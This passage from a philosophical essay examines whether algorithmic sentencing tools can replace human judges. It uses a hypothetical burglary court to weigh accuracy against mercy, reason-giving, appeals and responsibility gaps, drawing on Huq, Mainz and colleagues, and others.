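Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle, and even if machines become better by every measure of utility. A program would not be showing mercy if it shortened the sentence of every burglar with a dying parent, because it would be applying a rule, or if it shortened one sentence in ten at random.

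Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody has a right to mercy and criminal courts seldom show it. But people can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it, as a prisoner does when he petitions for a pardon. If Webb may ask for mercy, someone must be able to grant it.

That person need not control the whole sentence. The program could set a term that Hollis may shorten but never lengthen. Nobody would then serve longer than the program recommended, so the forty would not serve extra time in exchange for mercy shown to others. Her errors would instead harm the victims of burglars she released too early. A judge who was biased against Black offenders, as some in Virginia may have been, could also still discriminate by choosing whom to spare.

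### Reasons from someone who can change her mind

Webb may care less about Hollis's sympathy than about having a chance to reply. On this view, the state owes a defendant reasons from someone who can revise them in response to what he says.

Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why this is needed. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Webb needs someone like that if the arrest on his record belongs to another man.

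A court could formally meet this requirement without giving him much. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits in Nevada, using hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the agency would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes could hardly check a draft against a transcript, and she would know that signing it avoided an investigation. Sentencing differs from deciding benefits, but a judge with a full caseload would face similar pressures.

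Huq disputes the requirement itself, pointing out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that the reasons for a machine's decision already exist in the choices its designers made. These arguments are weak at sentencing, where the law generally expects an explanation. The designers can explain why arrests add points, but they can't explain Webb's sentence because they know nothing about the case.

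Huq's evidence about human review is harder to answer. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding on judges. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities rose as well. In several studies of risk tools, probation officers and other professionals made predictions less accurate when they overrode the tools. Huq admits in a note that we need some idea of why we punish before we can call a disparity unjustified. But what happened after the 2005 ruling makes it difficult to assume that more human discretion means better justice.

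Huq also considers a narrower right, in which a human reviews only decisions that go against someone. Suppose the program gives 100 burglars an extra year, wrongly in 20 cases, and all of them appeal. A reviewer who judges three-quarters of each group correctly would fix 15 of the 20 mistakes, but she would also cut the sentences of 20 of the 80 who were dangerous. The number of mistakes would rise from 20 to 25. If wrongly adding a year is twice as bad as wrongly removing one, the appeals still do more good than harm, since the 15 corrections count as 30 against 20 new mistakes. He also expects wealth or social class to affect who appeals, so the people who most need a correction may not get one.

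These figures would be much better if reviewers checked only facts. A reviewer who asks whether Webb is dangerous is making another prediction, and the program may well predict better than she does. But she can check whether the arrest was his by comparing fingerprints or finding the original file, and she should nearly always be right. A court could allow appeals over facts with little risk to accuracy.

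According to Huq, the important question in Taylor's case is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake about her. After all, we accept some wrongful convictions when we convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt. That is a good answer to complaints about errors nobody can identify in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving an error in place after someone has found it. A court that expects to imprison a few innocent people each year still may not keep a man in prison after learning that he is innocent. Once Webb's lawyer proves that the arrest was not his, someone must have the power to change the sentence. This seems the most secure argument for human responsibility, but it requires only that a person be able to revise the decision, not make it in the first place.

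### A right to a human decision, or to a better machine?

Huq makes these criticisms as part of a case against a general right to a human decision, such as the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. Since people design every tool, he thinks the right would mean something only if it required human judgment after the machine had classified someone. He concludes that neither accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, the character of the state's reasoning nor wider effects on society can justify the right. Huq's article is a case against such a right, although Susienka lists him among its advocates.

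Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the tool meets the industry's usual standards and doesn't rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

He thinks machines are suited to predictions, including those made at bail and sentencing, when there are enough past data, but not to decisions with an ethical element. He would let a good tool decide how risky Webb is, but not whether that risk justifies a fourth year in prison. He bases this limit on what machines can do, and he wrote before language models could draft a reasoned judgment. If the limit is only technical, better machines might remove it, though courts would still have no way to test a program's value judgments.

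For a similar reason, we should be careful with the figures for Hollis's court. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them, and replies that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The figures leave these considerations out, because counting needless years in prison presupposes that we already know which years are needless.

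Critics of human judgment can fairly reply that people sometimes prefer a human out of prejudice against machines. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The city returned to human decisions and found such pipes far less often. Only the result matters when a city looks for bad pipes, so this preference is hard to defend. Huq suspects that some demands for human review of decisions about people are also little more than taste, which the next generation may not share.

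We can test whether an objection to a machine is prejudice by imagining a human official doing the same thing. We would object if an official gave Webb four years on the basis of a secret formula and refused to discuss it, so our objection to an unexplained sentence is not a bias against machines. But we would not mind if a clerk added up the points on a published checklist, so someone who objects only when a computer does the sum may simply distrust computers.

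One can also support using algorithms in sentencing without supporting full deference to them. Vincent Chiao's proposal, for example, would only show Hollis what sentences are usual. If twenty of the forty extra years came from judges who did not realise how harsh they were, this information might prevent some of those years, and a judge could still answer for each sentence. Ryberg's worry that average sentences may themselves be too severe would remain.

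### Would it be better if no one were responsible?

A few philosophers think a responsibility gap may be good in some way. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, assume that such gaps exist and imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide on applications for financial aid. Both make equally many mistakes, and some people will be refused money they are due either way. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them.

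Being responsible for a wrong can be bad for a person because of what follows, such as blame, dismissal or a guilty conscience. Mainz and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Victor Tadros, think it is also bad in itself. In their example, your daughter Anna and someone called Dora die in a fight that one of them wrongfully started. Only you will ever see the evidence of who started it. You would still hope that it wasn't Anna, although nobody can punish or blame her now. Mainz and colleagues conclude that the government has a reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

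They accept for the sake of argument that being responsible for a right decision makes a person's life go better. To show that this need not rescue human decision-makers, they give a right decision a value of 10 and a wrong one a value of −10. An official who is right only four times in ten then averages

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

for each decision, whereas an AI system that leaves nobody responsible scores 0. But Hollis was right about sixty of a hundred defendants. The same calculation gives her an average of +2, which favours keeping her. The result changes only if being responsible for a wrong decision is more than one and a half times as bad as being responsible for a right one is good. Mainz and colleagues think wrong decisions may indeed count for more, especially when they come from prejudice.

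A more serious difficulty is that making a mistake is not necessarily doing wrong. If Hollis weighed Webb's risk carefully and he turned out to be one of the forty-five, she did no wrong that a machine could have saved her from. The argument works better for people who behave badly. Mainz and colleagues describe two racist employees who reject Black job applicants, and argue that the employees' own lives would go better if an AI system took over the work. A court should remove a racist judge, but for the defendants' sake, and the benefit to the judge adds very little to the case for removal.

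Mainz and colleagues describe a related argument by John Danaher about tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and a person must fail in one of them. Such choices can trouble people for years, and Danaher argues that handing them to machines can reduce the moral and psychological burden. Suppose Hollis must sentence a single mother for a serious assault. The victim has a strong claim to see the crime punished, but the woman's children have a strong claim not to lose her. A judge who sees many such cases might sleep badly or leave the job, and the court has good reason to care about that.

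If a program decided instead, Hollis would not have to make the choice, but the children would still lose their mother. The court might also lose the person most likely to notice what the sentence had done to the family and to delay its start while relatives arranged care. Susienka would add that a judge should not be unmoved by such a decision. The court could ease the burden on Hollis by having two or three judges decide these cases together, and they could still explain the sentence to the woman.

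Sentencing also differs from the financial aid example. An official who wrongly refuses aid harms the applicant by mistake, and the government owes the applicant the money. A court that sends Webb to prison harms him deliberately, and it owes him an explanation even if the sentence is right. A responsibility gap would benefit the person who imposes the punishment but harm the person who undergoes it. Mainz and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only to have found one reason among others. But at sentencing, that reason seems too weak to justify leaving Webb with no one who can answer him.

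### Three claims about the same court

People who insist that accuracy can't replace accountability may mean that accountability matters more, that it limits how a court may pursue accuracy, or that it is a separate good a court can provide in other ways. These claims would lead Hollis's court to do different things.

If accountability outweighs accuracy, the court should let its judges keep deciding and accept 100 needless years in prison instead of 60. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez come closest to this position, because they offer a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines are better by every measure of utility. The harm is easier to assess from a defendant's point of view. Before anyone knows how the cases will turn out, each of the 1,000 burglars faces an extra 4 per cent chance of losing a year so that a human can decide. Some might accept that risk in return for a hearing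 before a person, but many would not, and it is hard to see why the court should insist on it for their benefit. A defender of the claim would also have to say whether human judgment is still worth keeping if it led to 400 extra needless years rather than 40.

If accountability is a limit, the court may pursue accuracy only by methods that leave someone able to explain and revise each sentence. Suppose the program that reduces the needless years to 60 is secret, while judges using a published points system could reduce them to 70 and explain every sentence they gave. The court would have to choose the points system, which would result in ten more needless years than the secret program but thirty fewer than the judges' present practice.

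Courts already accept some limits of this kind, such as refusing to admit forced confessions even though some are true. But that rule protects defendants, whereas this one would keep ten of them in prison for an extra year. The court could reply that nobody outside the company can properly check whether the secret program is as good as it seems, and that the state should not punish people for reasons it can't give them. If independent testers confirm the program's accuracy figures, only the second reason remains, and the ten prisoners may still find it hard to accept. If the company's trade secrets are the only obstacle, the court should try to buy the right to publish the formula before asking anyone to spend longer in prison.

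If accountability is a separate good, the court could let the program set every sentence and make up for the lost human decision with appeals, audits and compensation. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems as a whole. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. The paper also concludes that the law needs other mechanisms to support human agency, because keeping humans in the loop is not enough.

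This arrangement could give some defendants more human attention than they get now. At fifteen minutes each, 1,000 hearings take 250 hours. If only 200 burglars appealed, the judges could spend an hour and a quarter on each. Regular audits could also find errors that can't be seen in any single file.

Each of these remedies is incomplete. An audit shows the public how well the program works but doesn't explain Webb's sentence to him. It also can't condemn his crime, which Taylor thinks a sentence should do. Compensation works for mistakes that someone can prove, such as the wrong arrest, but it wouldn't help Webb if his file was correct and he was one of the forty-five. An appeal would let him argue with a person, but only after the program had set his sentence, and only if he knew enough to appeal or had a lawyer who did.

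The court would also have to decide what an appeal covers. If judges may correct only factual errors, still nobody can consider mercy for Webb or whether his burglary deserves four years. If they may reconsider the whole sentence, they can answer him fully, but they may bring back some of the errors the program avoided. And if every burglar asked for such a review, the judges would again have only fifteen minutes for each case.
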